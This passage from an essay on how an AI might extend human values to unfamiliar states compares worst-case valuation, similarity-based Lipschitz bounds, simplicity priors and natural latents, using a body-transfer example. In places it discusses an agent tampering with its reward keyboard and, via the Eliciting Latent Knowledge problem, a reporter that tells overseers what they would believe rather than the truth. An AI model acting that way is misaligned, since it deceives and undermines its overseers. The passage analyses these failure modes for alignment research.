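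The worst case depends on which outcome counts as zero. An agent that maximizes average value makes the same choice wherever the zero is, but a worst-case agent may not. Option A is worth 6 on every extension, and Option B is worth anywhere from 0 to 10:

| Outcome that counts as zero | Worst case for A | Worst case for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's death | 6 | 0 | A |
| The result of Option B | −4 | 0 | B |

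Counting death as zero puts every extension on the same scale, whereas counting B's result as zero makes B worth 0 by definition and moves all the uncertainty to A. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed this problem and tried several reference points. The average features from training worked best, which they attributed to the similarity between their training and test maps. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

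### Pessimism about the whole world model

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, took the worst case over entire world models, each of which predicts the agent's observations and rewards. Their agent starts with the most probable model and adds others in order of probability until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then follows the policy whose lowest expected reward across these models is highest. It sometimes lets a mentor act instead, with a probability that shrinks toward zero.

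The parameter β sets how pessimistic the AI is. Suppose the AI gives probability 0.9 to a model in which Option B is worth 10 and 0.1 to one in which it is worth 0. If β is 0.85, the first model's probability already exceeds β, so the AI considers only that model and chooses B. If β is 0.95, the AI must include both models. The worst case for B is then 0, and the AI chooses A.

Cohen and Hutter's main safety result concerns unprecedented events. Let E be any event that has never happened and that a computer could recognize within limits on time and memory fixed in advance. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time, except through an action the mentor picks, is at least

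1 − (1 − β)/w,

where w is the probability that the agent initially gives to a particular "doomsday" model. This model matches the real world until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. (Cohen and Hutter write w as a product of two terms.) The proof assumes that the true world is among the models the agent considers.

The true model and the doomsday model make the same predictions until E happens, so no earlier observation can favor the true one. If β is high enough, the doomsday model therefore stays in the set, and causing E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent will choose any action with a better worst case, or defer to the mentor if there is none.

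Nobody has to describe E in advance or even know that it would be bad, which is an advantage over a list of forbidden outcomes. But the required β can be very close to 1. If w is one in a million, β must be at least 0.99999999 to keep the risk below 1 percent, and a β of 0.99 guarantees nothing. Designers also can't calculate w for a catastrophe they haven't thought of.

The guarantee applies to good events as well as bad ones. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably never perform the first successful body transfer unless its mentor chose to. However, Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as its mentor. In one toy case it does better, because the mentor chooses between two actions by coin toss and the agent learns to favor the more rewarding one. Computing the agent is practical only with very simple sets of models.

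They also argue informally that pessimism discourages tampering. An agent may be unsure whether its reward is the number someone types at a keyboard or how satisfied its operators are. Taking over the keyboard would be very good under the first theory but very bad under the second, so a pessimistic agent would leave it alone.

### When to be cautious

Armstrong complains that parameters like β don't determine when an AI should be cautious. He wants it to become conservative when its reward function splinters, and more so the more it splinters. The complaint is only partly fair to Cohen and Hutter. They prove that the agent's leading models become accurate about the course it actually follows, so in familiar situations the worst-case value will eventually be close to the ordinary estimate. But β still sets how unlikely a bad possibility must be before the AI may ignore it, and the human's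 values don't determine whether that threshold should be one in ten or one in a million. If B's value is undetermined, there are no probabilities to compare with β. Taking the worst case over all admissible extensions avoids this problem because it doesn't use probabilities.

Armstrong has also proposed a feature-preserving reward, which penalizes unfamiliar situations directly. Suppose an AI learns to tell happy people from sad ones. There were no robots in its training, so nothing in its reward stops it from replacing people with cheerful humanoid robots. Let R(e) be the reward learned in training for a situation e, and Q(e) the probability of that situation under the training model. One simple version of the new reward is

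R(e) + c · ln Q(e),

where c sets the strength of the penalty. A situation with probability zero would get a penalty of minus infinity, so Armstrong suggests a lower limit. Say that each covered state had probability ½ in training, and that the AI treats every mixed state as if it had probability 1/1,000. Even if the learned reward for Option B is 10, the AI will choose B only if c is below about 0.64. The choice of c is then as hard to justify as the choice of β.

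Armstrong concedes that the penalty is probably too strict. If the date is one of the features, everything that happens after training is atypical. He suggests letting some features vary freely. A medical AI might treat digestion and brain activity as separate, for example, even though healthy people normally have both. But letting the body vary while memories and awareness stay fixed amounts to deciding that a new body is acceptable, and the AI was supposed to treat that question with caution.

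### Producing and protecting

A narrow concept is cautious only when the AI's job is to produce instances of it. If the AI must avoid destroying them, the wide concept is the cautious one:

| Instruction | Narrow reading (all three features) | Wide reading (any feature) |
|---|---|---|
| Produce survivors | The AI produces only undisputed survivors. | The AI may count a body without memories or awareness as a success. |
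| Never destroy a survivor | The AI may switch off the life support of someone in a new body. | The AI protects everyone in a mixed state. |

An AI could use the narrow reading for its goals and the wide one for its prohibitions. This is cautious in both directions, but it won't settle every case. If two patients need the same machine and one of them is in a new body, the prohibition protects both but doesn't determine who should get it. Instructions that apply to every instance of something are also awkward. An AI told to paint all cars pink will miss some if it reads "car" narrowly, and may paint everything that could possibly be a car if it reads the word widely.

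Worst-case valuation doesn't automatically choose the right reading. Suppose a patient already has a new body and depends on a machine, and the AI could gain 0.1 by using the machine for something else, which would kill the patient. If death counts as zero, keeping the patient alive has a worst case of 0 and reusing the machine is worth 0.1, so the AI reuses it. If the present situation counts as zero, reusing the machine has a worst case of −9.9, so the AI keeps the patient alive. Counting the present situation as zero protects this patient, but that situation is an uncovered state, and counting an uncovered state as zero also made the AI choose Option B in the earlier table.

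### How caution fails

A powerful AI may search for strange cases even inside a narrow boundary. An AI told to produce smiles might accept only smiles on real human heads whose owners feel pleasure, which excludes tiny molecular smiley faces, and might use only existing drugs. These limits would still allow heroin, which, as Arbital points out, is an existing drug. Likewise, a patient who is permanently paralyzed and in pain could have the same body, memories and unbroken awareness, and so be worth 10.

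Arbital considers a rule that would treat a case as unfamiliar if it is the only one inside the boundary with some special property the AI is looking for. But anything an AI plans is special in at least one way, because the AI planned it.

The choice of features can also keep worst-case valuation from being cautious. For an AI that considers only rules that count features, the worst case for B is 6⅔, so it would choose B as the cautious option. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a similar warning about describing terrain by its color values, since no weighted sum of those values is likely to match what Alice wants.

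Worst-case planning also misses good surprises. The robot that avoids lava would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold too. The AI would choose the operation over B even at a 1 percent chance of success, because 0.1 is more than B's worst case of 0. The method also ignores comparisons that the AI could justifiably make. Option C, which loses awareness as well as the body, ties with B because both have a worst case of 0, even though no extension that meets the human's condition ranks C above B. The AI could break ties in favor of the option that is at least as good on every such extension.

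### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI's guidance for its models is based more on judgment than on worst cases. In October 2026 the company revised its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models should use good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that a new subsection explains how models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. To minimize harm, models should respect firm safety boundaries and consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions.

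This advice works best where people already know which consequences are good. The consequences of Option B are foreseeable, but people have not settled how good they are. Mowshowitz (2026) makes a related criticism in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, that several considerations already settle the answers to many of the new examples. These examples therefore don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

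### Safety, competitiveness and faithfulness

Worst-case valuation gives the AI the best result it can guarantee. Option A is worth 6 on every admissible extension, while B is not guaranteed to be worth that much. The guarantee holds only if the human's real values are among those extensions and the AI has a sensible zero point.

A cautious AI is faster than one that defers because it can act without waiting for a person, but it gives up most of what unfamiliar states might offer. According to a comment on Arbital's list of open problems, conservatism leaves an AI at "a significant disadvantage" compared with one that isn't conservative. Flagging unusual steps recovers some of the loss but takes up people's time.

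The AI, not the human, chose the value of 0 for Option B. If the human would have said 10, the AI acts against their values. If they have no view, 0 doesn't represent their values any better than 6⅔ does. The AI can avoid misrepresenting them by reporting that B's value is unknown and that it used 0 as a precaution. This tells a doctor or patient that there is still a question to ask about B, which they may never ask if they are told that B is worthless.

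## Extending values by similarity to covered states

Worst-case valuation gives Option B the same value as death, although the person in the new body keeps two of a survivor's three features. An AI could instead assume that people value similar states about equally. It would then give an uncovered state a value close to those of the covered states most like it.

### Upper and lower bounds

Write V(s) for the value of state s and d(s, s′) for the distance between two states, which is small when they are similar. The assumption is that for some number L and any two states,

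|V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ L · d(s, s′).

A value function is Lipschitz continuous if the values of any two states differ by at most a constant, L, times the distance between the states. L therefore limits how fast value can change. Plaut and colleagues relied on a similar assumption when they let an agent reuse a mentor's advice in nearby states.

Each covered state c limits the value of an uncovered state x, because V(x) can be at most L · d(x, c) above or below V(c). V(x) must respect all of these limits at once, so it lies between the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit:

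max over c of [V(c) − L · d(x, c)] ≤ V(x) ≤ min over c of [V(c) + L · d(x, c)].

Petrakis (2018) explains in *McShane-Whitney extensions in constructive analysis* that this range is never empty if the covered values obey the assumption. Suppose the lower limit from one covered state, c, were above the upper limit from another, c′. Then V(c) and V(c′) would differ by more than L times the length of the route from c to c′ through x. The direct route is at most as long, so V(c) and V(c′) would break the assumption.

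In the 1930s, Edward McShane and Hassler Whitney independently found that giving every state its lower bound produces an extension that obeys the assumption everywhere, as does giving every state its upper bound. Gutev (2024) points out in *On real-valued functions of Lipschitz type* that every other extension that obeys the assumption lies between these two, so the assumption can't support tighter bounds.

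The bounds on a state's value can widen as the state gets farther from those already covered. Sanjuan, Sánchez Pérez and Arnau (2026), in *Robust Pair–Restricted Lipschitz Regression with Global–Local Transfer*, note that the gap between the bounds is at most 2L times the distance to the nearest covered state, where L is the Lipschitz constant.

### How large is L?

The simplest distance counts the features on which two states differ. Option B's state is then at distance 1 from the state with all three features, which is worth 10, and at distance 2 from the state with none, which is worth 0. If L is 5, the first comparison limits B's value to between 5 and 15, and the second limits it to between −10 and 10. B's value must therefore be between 5 and 10, so B could be worth more or less than Option A, which is worth 6. If the operation also changed how the patient experiences time, B's state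 would be one step farther from both covered states, and the range would widen to between 0 and 15.

A smaller L gives a narrower range. The two covered states are 3 apart and differ in value by 10, so L must be at least 10/3. At that minimum, B's lower bound is 10 − 10/3 and its upper bound is 2 × 10/3. Both equal 6⅔, so B wins.

The smallest L that fits the covered states may be too small for the others. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, used the same kind of bounds to estimate the results of actions nobody had tried. They warn that data give only a lower limit on L, since outcomes may change faster where there are no data. In one of their tests, an L of 2 was compatible with the fitted model in every sample of 4,000 data points, but in only 11 percent of samples of 10,000. With only two data points, the AI in the running example could easily underestimate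 L.

Khan and colleagues recommend working out how large L can be before a decision changes, then judging whether a limit that low is plausible. B is at least as good as A if L is at most 4, meaning that changing any one feature shifts the value by at most 4. But the body is one of the features, so anyone who accepts this limit has already agreed that a new body lowers the value of the patient's state by at most 4, which is what the AI needed to find out.

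### The choice of distance

Suppose the AI's model lists the skeleton, the organs and the skin separately, so that the body counts three times as much as memories or awareness. The two covered states are now 5 apart, and the smallest possible L is 2. B's state is 3 from full survival and 2 from death, so with L at 2 its lower bound is 10 − 6 = 4 and its upper bound is 0 + 4 = 4. B is therefore worth exactly 4, and A ranks higher.

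Another measure treats the eight states as the corners of a cube and uses the straight-line distance between them, which is the square root of the number of features on which they differ. Sanjuan and colleagues use a weighted version of this measure.

| Distance | Smallest possible L | Value of B at that L | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of differing features | 3.33 | 6.67 | B |
| The same, with the body counted three times | 2 | 4 | A |
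| Straight line between corners of a cube | 5.77 | 4.2 to 8.2 | Unsettled |

The human's values are the same in all three rows. In the first two, as in Armstrong's refactorings, B is worth 10(1 − α), where α is the body's share of the total weight. The similarity assumption doesn't determine α, because α depends on the distance chosen. Choosing the distance amounts to judging how much a body matters, although it looks like a technical setting.

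Sanjuan and colleagues choose the weights that best predict known results. This would work if the human had already valued many states that differed in one feature at a time. But the two covered states differ in all three features, so they give no reason to prefer one set of weights to another.

### Distances from the AI's representation

A neural network represents a word, picture or situation as a long list of numbers, and the distance between two lists is easy to compute. For familiar objects, these distances can agree well with human judgments of similarity. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study by Du and colleagues of 4.7 million judgments about which of three objects is the odd one out, covering 1,854 objects. The similarities two AI models learned aligned strongly with people's.

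Agreement is weaker in other tests. In *Aligned Machine*, Li, Groos and Bent (2026) asked 115 people to compare two pairs of words or pictures and choose the more similar pair. Twelve widely used models agreed only partly with the 2,875 answers. Disagreement among the participants may explain part of the mismatch, because no model can match two people who made opposite choices.

The evidence on moral concepts is mixed. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models arrange these concepts much as people do. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested whether three small open models separate concerns that protect individuals (care, fairness and liberty) from those that hold groups together (loyalty, authority and sanctity), as one theory of moral psychology predicts. The models showed no evidence of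 this division, and most consistently paired care with sanctity. But six concerns can form two groups of three in only ten ways, so the test could not have reached the usual standard of statistical significance.

Models can also reach the same verdicts as people for different reasons. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) compared people's views of whistleblowers with those of five models. The models reproduced some of the overall judgments but described the whistleblowers' motives as kinder and less hostile than people did. An AI that extends people's values to new cases needs to match their reasons as well as their verdicts, since motives that usually occur together may not do so in a new case.

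### Distances from human judgments

The AI could instead ask people how similar the states are. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested how much human-like similarity helps. They collected moral ratings of 50 actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. A simple learning program received feedback on 25 of the actions and then chose among the other 25, using similarities supplied by one of 20 language models. The closer those similarities were to human ones, the better the program chose. Their mathematical analysis suggests that errors about how new actions resemble old ones do more harm than errors about how the old ones resemble each other. Nobody has had a chance to check how an uncovered state resembles covered ones. People could also rate the 25 held-out actions, whereas a new body may have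 no correct rating.

Human similarity judgments also depend on context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the task is to pick the odd one out from pictures of a dog, a canoe and a horse pulling a cart. A model that did not use context picked the dog, because the other two pictures show vehicles. People who also saw a picture of a deer picked the canoe. Letting the model adjust its similarities to the context improved its accuracy by up to 15 percent.

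The human in the running example might likewise give the body more weight after a conversation about athletes than after one about dementia. The AI would then get a different α from each conversation. Born and colleagues also cite the psychologist Amos Tversky, who found that people may judge A to be more like B than B is like A. A distance has to be the same in both directions, so it can't reproduce such judgments exactly.

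Even a perfect measure of how similar people find two states might be the wrong one for extending their values. A woman may find her husband's identical twin extremely similar to her husband without valuing their company equally.

### Distances from causal structure

The AI could also compare states by what would happen next. Two states would be close if every available action led to similar results from both. This measure fits well with the concept map, which must preserve the effects of actions, and it ignores differences that have no consequences.

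But the AI still has to decide which results count as similar. Reinforcement learning researchers use distances of this kind, called bisimulation metrics, but these usually start from differences in reward, which are unknown for an uncovered state. The AI could start from observable results instead, but someone would have to decide how much each result matters. For example, the person in the new body would recognize their sister but could not unlock their phone with a fingerprint.

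### Values that jump

Some values seem to change abruptly. The same surgeon may make the same movements in an operation that the patient agreed to and in one that goes ahead a minute after the patient withdrew consent. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, measured jumps like this by making small changes to descriptions of 30 actions. They collected ratings from 374 people and several language models, on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical).

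| Change in the description | People's average rating | GPT-4o-mini's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to "shame" him becomes to "shave" him | −2.94 to 0.48 | −3.90 to −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free "wrongfully" convicted prisoners becomes "rightfully" | 2.60 to −1.35 | 3.86 to 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill "stray cats" becomes "rats" | −2.78 to 1.24 | −3.96 to −1.59 |

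People's ratings moved by 2.20 on average, and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. The models are old, and newer ones may respond more to such changes, but the human ratings alone are a problem for any distance based on wording. A one-letter change moved the first rating by 3.42. If distance counted letters, L would have to be at least 3.42, and the rating of one description would put no limit on the rating of another that differed by three letters.

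Whether someone is bound by a promise depends on the past. Two people may be in nearly the same situation today, except that one promised last month to help a friend move. Their situations would be close under a distance that compares only present states, but a distance that compares histories could separate them. Sanjuan and colleagues measure distance between histories to predict births on pig farms from the previous months' weather and production.

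Identity is harder to handle. Suppose a machine makes a copy of a patient that matches the original in every feature the AI measures. The distance between the patient and the copy is zero, so the assumption requires them to have the same value, but the patient's children might strongly disagree that they do.

Death may be less of a jump in value than it looks. Doctors can sometimes restart a stopped heart, and if the distance between states depends on the patient's chance of recovery instead of their heartbeat, value may fall steeply but gradually. Choosing better features can remove some apparent jumps, if someone knows which features matter.

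If there are finitely many states and no two are at distance zero, some L is large enough to fit the human's values. Jumps in those values therefore cannot refute the assumption, but they can make it useless. When features are counted equally and L reaches 10, B's lower bound falls to 0 and its upper bound is above 10, so the AI learns nothing about B from its resemblance to survival.

### Many small steps

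Suppose surgeons can replace a patient's body one percent at a time, leaving memories and awareness intact. The human judges that neighboring stages differ in value by at most 0.1 and lets the AI make changes that small without asking. After 100 permitted changes, the patient has an entirely new body, and the human says this result is worth 0. Philosophers call such a sequence a sorites series, after the Greek word for a heap, because removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else.

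The human hasn't contradicted themselves, since 100 losses of 0.1 add up to 10. The AI went wrong by treating each stage as a new starting point. The lower bound after k steps, measured from the original state, is 10 − 0.1k. It reaches 6, the value of Option A, after 40 steps, so an AI that kept track of the total would have had reason to stop and ask by then.

A stricter human might insist that no single step makes any difference, that the first stage is worth 10, and that the last is worth 0. No extension can satisfy all three claims, because at least one step must lower the value by 0.1 or more. The AI should then report the conflict and let the human decide which claim to give up.

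One reply to such series is to let L vary from place to place. Gutev describes a version of the bounds that gives each covered state its own constant. If the constant is 10/3 for full survival and 10 for death, Option B lies between 6⅔ and 13⅓, so it beats Option A even though value may change very fast near death. But we can still miss a steep stretch among uncovered states, because measuring how fast value changes near covered states doesn't tell us how fast it changes elsewhere. Gutev mentions the function sin(1/t), whose steepness is limited near every positive t but grows without limit as t approaches zero.

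Another reply is to mark known thresholds and compare states only with others on the same side. An operation without consent would then get its bounds only from other operations without consent, even if it closely resembled one with consent. If the human says that losing the original body is a threshold, full survival no longer limits B. Only death remains for comparison, and with L at 5 the range becomes −10 to 10. The threshold prevents a false inference but leaves the AI with almost no information. The threshold also has to be known in advance, and because concepts have open texture, people will probably not discover some thresholds until a new case crosses them.

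### Safety, competitiveness and faithfulness

An AI can use the whole range between the bounds or pick a single value inside it. Sanjuan and colleagues combine the bounds as

λ · lower bound + (1 − λ) · upper bound,

where λ is between 0 and 1. With B between 5 and 10, this equals 10 − 5λ, so B wins if λ is below 0.8 and A wins if it is above. Setting λ to 1 gives the worst-case choice. Every λ yields an extension that obeys the similarity assumption, so the assumption can't justify one over another.

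The bounds are safe to use if L and the distance are right, because no result can then be worse than its lower bound. A single estimate doesn't give this guarantee, and an AI that searches many unfamiliar states for the highest estimate will tend to find states whose value it has overestimated. Khan and colleagues compared the two approaches on records from Yahoo's front page in 2009. They hid the outcomes of showing certain articles to certain users, then estimated the click rate of a policy that showed those users those articles. A fitted model's single estimate was too high. The bounds widened as the model's error grew, so their width gave some indication of the error.

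Single values have an advantage over bounds because they rank every pair of options. *Dreaming machine learning* (2019) used McShane's formula this way to assign rewards to invented states of financial markets, so that a trading program could practice on them. Bounds can also be useful. In the Yahoo test, with L at 1, they were 73 to 92 percent narrower than bounds that ignored similarity, but that test described each user by only five numbers. Khan and colleagues warn that when there are very many features, as in an advanced AI's world model, most states may be far apart and the bounds loose.

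The bounds reflect the human's values only if the human accepts both the distance and L. The AI can make this dependence explicit by reporting that B is at least as good as A if no single feature is worth more than 4, a condition the human can check and reject. If the AI reports only that B is worth 6⅔, it hides the judgment about how much a body matters, and the human cannot correct it.

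## Extending values by the simplest rule

An AI could look for a rule that gives every covered state its known value, then apply that rule to uncovered states, instead of using a distance to compare them with familiar ones. Many rules would fit the known values, so the AI needs a way to choose among them. When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, and an AI could choose among theories of what a person values in the same way.

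### Weights and the word "grue"

A simplicity prior makes this preference exact. A rule's Kolmogorov complexity, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program for it in some fixed programming language. Each rule starts with a weight proportional to 2^(−K), so every extra bit halves the weight. The AI then discards the rules that contradict human values in the covered states and takes a weighted average of what the others imply.

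The AI needs some preference of this kind. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the point with an invented word, "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Suppose the date is next New Year's Day. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green", but the grue rule implies that emeralds dug up next year will be blue.

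A rule for extending values can be as contrived as grue. For example, one rule says that a person survives if they keep all three features, except that nobody survives an operation on the first Tuesday of 2031. This rule fits every case the human has met so far. Armstrong's "natural" refactorings exclude such rules, but their definition relies on the word "simply", and Armstrong does not settle how to measure simplicity.

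Whether "grue" is more complicated than "green" depends on which words one starts with. In English, "grue" is more complicated because its definition mentions a date. But imagine people who grew up with "grue" and with "bleen", which applies to things examined before the date if they are blue and to all other things if they are green. They would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and bleen otherwise", so in their language "green" is the word whose definition mentions a date. A simplicity prior therefore excludes strange rules only if its language already has the right vocabulary.

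### A choice that turns on two bits

Three short rules fit the two covered states in the running example. A person might survive if they have the same body, if they keep their memories, or if they have unbroken awareness. Option B, the new body, is worth 0 on the first rule and 10 on the other two. If the three rules are equally long, B averages 6.67 and beats Option A, the operation, which is worth 6. The result changes if the language has a shorter or longer name for "same body":

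| Length of the "same body" rule, compared with the others | Its share of the weight | Value of B | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bits longer | 1/9 | 8.89 | B |
| Equal | 1/3 | 6.67 | B |
| One bit shorter | 1/2 | 5 | A |
| Two bits shorter | 2/3 | 3.33 | A |

Two bits is a small difference. In an efficient code, a word that occurs four times as often as another gets a name two bits shorter. If a hospital's AI used such a code and mentioned bodies four times as often as memories or awareness, it would choose the operation over B, whatever its patients cared about. The choice of language therefore determines how much the body counts, just as the choice of distance did.

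Rules that combine features also fit the covered states but usually get less weight because they are longer. However, a language might have a single word for a person who is intact in all three respects. The strictest rule could then be the shortest, and B's value would fall toward 0.

Mathematicians have a partial answer to the worry about languages. For any two languages, the values of K differ by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates one into the other. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this number can be arbitrarily large. When the AI makes predictions, evidence can still overcome the difference. If each observation halves the weight of a wrong theory relative to the right one, a 20-bit advantage for the wrong theory is gone after 20 observations.

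Nobody can observe the value of Option B in this way. An AI that watched a hundred body transfers would learn how the patients walk, talk and remember, but whatever it saw would be compatible with all three rules. Any advantage a rule had from its simplicity would last only until a human said what they thought of the result, and the AI would then be deferring to the human rather than relying on simplicity.

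The AI could also measure a rule's length in the language of the people it serves. People tend to have short words for whatever they need to keep track of, so their vocabulary is a rough record of what matters to them. That seems a good reason to prefer a rule about memories to one about blood calcium. But it is a poor reason to prefer a rule about memories to one about bodies, because people use some words often without caring much about what they refer to, and they developed the words "memory" and "body" in a world where the two stayed together.

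### Separating preferences from mistakes

So far, the AI has taken the values 10 and 0 as given. In practice it would have to infer them from what people say and do, and people make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether simplicity could separate what a person wants from the errors they make in pursuing it.

They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy covering every situation. If the person's actual policy is π, an account of the person is any pair for which

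p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann generously assume that the AI knows π perfectly, so it has nothing left to learn from watching. Even then, every possible reward function fits, because there is always a planner that ignores its input and produces π. The usual remedy for having too many theories is to prefer simple ones. But three absurd accounts turn out to be among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing. The reward is always zero, and the planner produces π regardless.
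- The person is perfectly rational. They get a reward of 1 for whatever they actually do and 0 for anything else, and they always take the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person is perfectly irrational. They get −1 for whatever they actually do and 0 for anything else, and they always take the action with the lowest immediate reward.

In any account of the person, applying p to R produces π, so no account can be much shorter than π itself. A few extra lines of code turn π into any of the three absurd accounts, so all three are close to the minimum length.

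A realistic account has to specify which choices were mistakes and how large the mistakes were. For example, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a social security number, can affect how much people will pay for goods. Armstrong and Mindermann note that the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The account must include such differences, but π does not show which part of a price was the mistake.

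They also prove that simplicity can't distinguish a reward function from its opposite. If the pair (p, R) fits the behavior, so does (−p, −R), where −p does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. The second pair is about as short as the first. The behavior of someone who loves life and protects it well can therefore be explained about as simply by saying that they hate life and fail at every attempt to end it.

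Fixing the covered values at 10 and 0 would rule out this double, but it wouldn't determine the values of the mixed states. Suppose the person would refuse a body transfer. They may think the result is worth 0, or think it is worth 10 but refuse because they are terrified of surgery. Predicting the refusal perfectly wouldn't be enough for an AI to determine which explanation is correct.

Only part of this argument has been proved. The proof applies to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, and one could design a language in which the true account of a person is the shortest. The claim that realistic accounts are longer than absurd ones is a conjecture. To support it, Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people disagree about what is rational, both between and within cultures, and that the order of questions can change how someone describes their own values.

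People judge one another's preferences and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them, with enough data, would be enough to infer what a person wants. One might be that people's choices better match what they want when they are calm and have time to think. But someone has to decide to rely on such an assumption, because a person's behavior doesn't show whether it is true.

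### When the wrong map is simpler

Simplicity can also select the wrong concept map. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the cameras will show after each possible plan. Another part, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter on cases simple enough that they are sure of the answer.

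Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator converts the predictor's picture of the vault into human concepts. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ when a plan fools the cameras. If a thief leaves a convincing fake, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". If people label a training case wrongly, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces the mistake.

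Penalizing complexity could favor a model that simulates a human over the translator, even though a model of a human is complicated. Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes how this could happen if the human's model of the world is far simpler than the predictor's and the translation between them is very complex. A reader's summary on the same page gives the example of a predictor that tracks billions of subatomic particles. Working out which of them make up the diamond could take more code than simulating what a person would guess.

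A penalty on computing time has the same weakness, because the human simulator may also be faster. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator could also earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to pick a story that fits the video.

The Alignment Research Center was looking for an approach with no counterexamples, and it says such situations may or may not come up in practice. It also limits the problem to questions with unambiguous answers. The question of whether the diamond is in the vault is about a covered state that people happen not to see. An uncovered state has no correct translation for the AI to find, but a human simulator would still produce an answer. Suppose a video of Option B shows the patient sitting up and asking for their sister by name.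 Viewers who know nothing about the transfer would say the patient survived, so the simulator's answer would be worth 10, even if the person in the bed were an actor who had studied the patient's life.

Armstrong is more hopeful in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 podcast interview. He imagines training an AI with videos of happy and sad people. The theory that the reward is for producing such videos always fits the data best. But an AI with a good model of the world should find the theory that the reward is for happy people not much more complicated. It should also find that theory far more plausible than one about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. If designers can recognize the first theory and rule it out, the next-best theory may be roughly what they wanted. Armstrong strongly believes this but says he has not proved it. Even if he is right, "people" has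 mixed cases of its own, and the theory's ranking would not determine whether "people" includes someone in a new body.

### Where the information comes from

A more general objection applies to any procedure that gives Option B a definite value. Two people can agree about both covered states but disagree about new bodies. If the covered states are the AI's only data, it has the same data about both people and must give both the same answer, which is wrong for at least one. Any information about how much a body matters must therefore come from the language, the prior or the design of the AI.

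The objection also applies to an AI that tries to stop before it extends a concept too far. Moving a patient to another room, turning them to face the window and replacing them with an exact mirror image are all simple geometric changes. The first two are harmless, but the third would leave the patient unable to live on ordinary food, because many molecules in food and in bodies come in left-handed and right-handed forms. Nobody would mind if a diamond were replaced by its mirror image. To know which changes go too far, the AI must know what people value in patients and in diamonds.

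An AI may need to learn more about a person's values to go even a short way beyond its data, though one reply is that it doesn't. For example, it can extend "the patient survived" to a patient in a different room if it has good evidence that only the room changed and that nobody cares which room it is, but evidence that nobody cares is itself information about values.

A better reply is that an AI could know far more about people than two covered states. People have written about amnesia, artificial limbs, identical twins and imaginary teleporters, and someone's attitude to a new body may be implicit in what they think about such cases. This answers the objection for values that people have but haven't expressed, but not for values that are undetermined. It also abandons the original idea, because the AI now relies mainly on a large number of human judgments and only secondarily on simplicity.

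### Natural latents

The best case for a privileged extension is that some concepts reflect how the world is organized, so very different minds will arrive at them. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a version of this claim in *Natural Latents*. This case does not depend on the length of any program.

A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly. Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latents. Alice's latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

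- **Mediation.** Once Λ is known, X₁ provides no further information about X₂.
- **Redundancy.** Anyone can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

Temperature is Wentworth and Lorell's standard example. X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of the molecules in two distant regions of a gas at equilibrium in a sealed container. Measuring either region gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, which satisfies redundancy. Once the temperature is known, X₁ and X₂ are almost independent, which satisfies mediation.

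Their main theorem is that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent of Bob's that also satisfies mediation. Mediation means that all the information X₁ and X₂ share passes through Bob's latent. Alice's latent can be determined from either X₁ or X₂ alone, so it is part of that shared information, and Bob's latent must contain it. If Alice's latent is temperature, for example, Bob could calculate it from his own concepts even if he had never heard of temperature.

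Natural latents are also the only latents that come with this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ gives no further information about X₂ once it is known. So if Alice's latent must be a function of whatever latent Bob chooses, it must be a function of X₁. Bob could also choose X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ as well. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

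The theorem allows for small errors. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails won, and does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two results usually agree, and knowing one batch leaves on average only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the winner in the other. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the winner.

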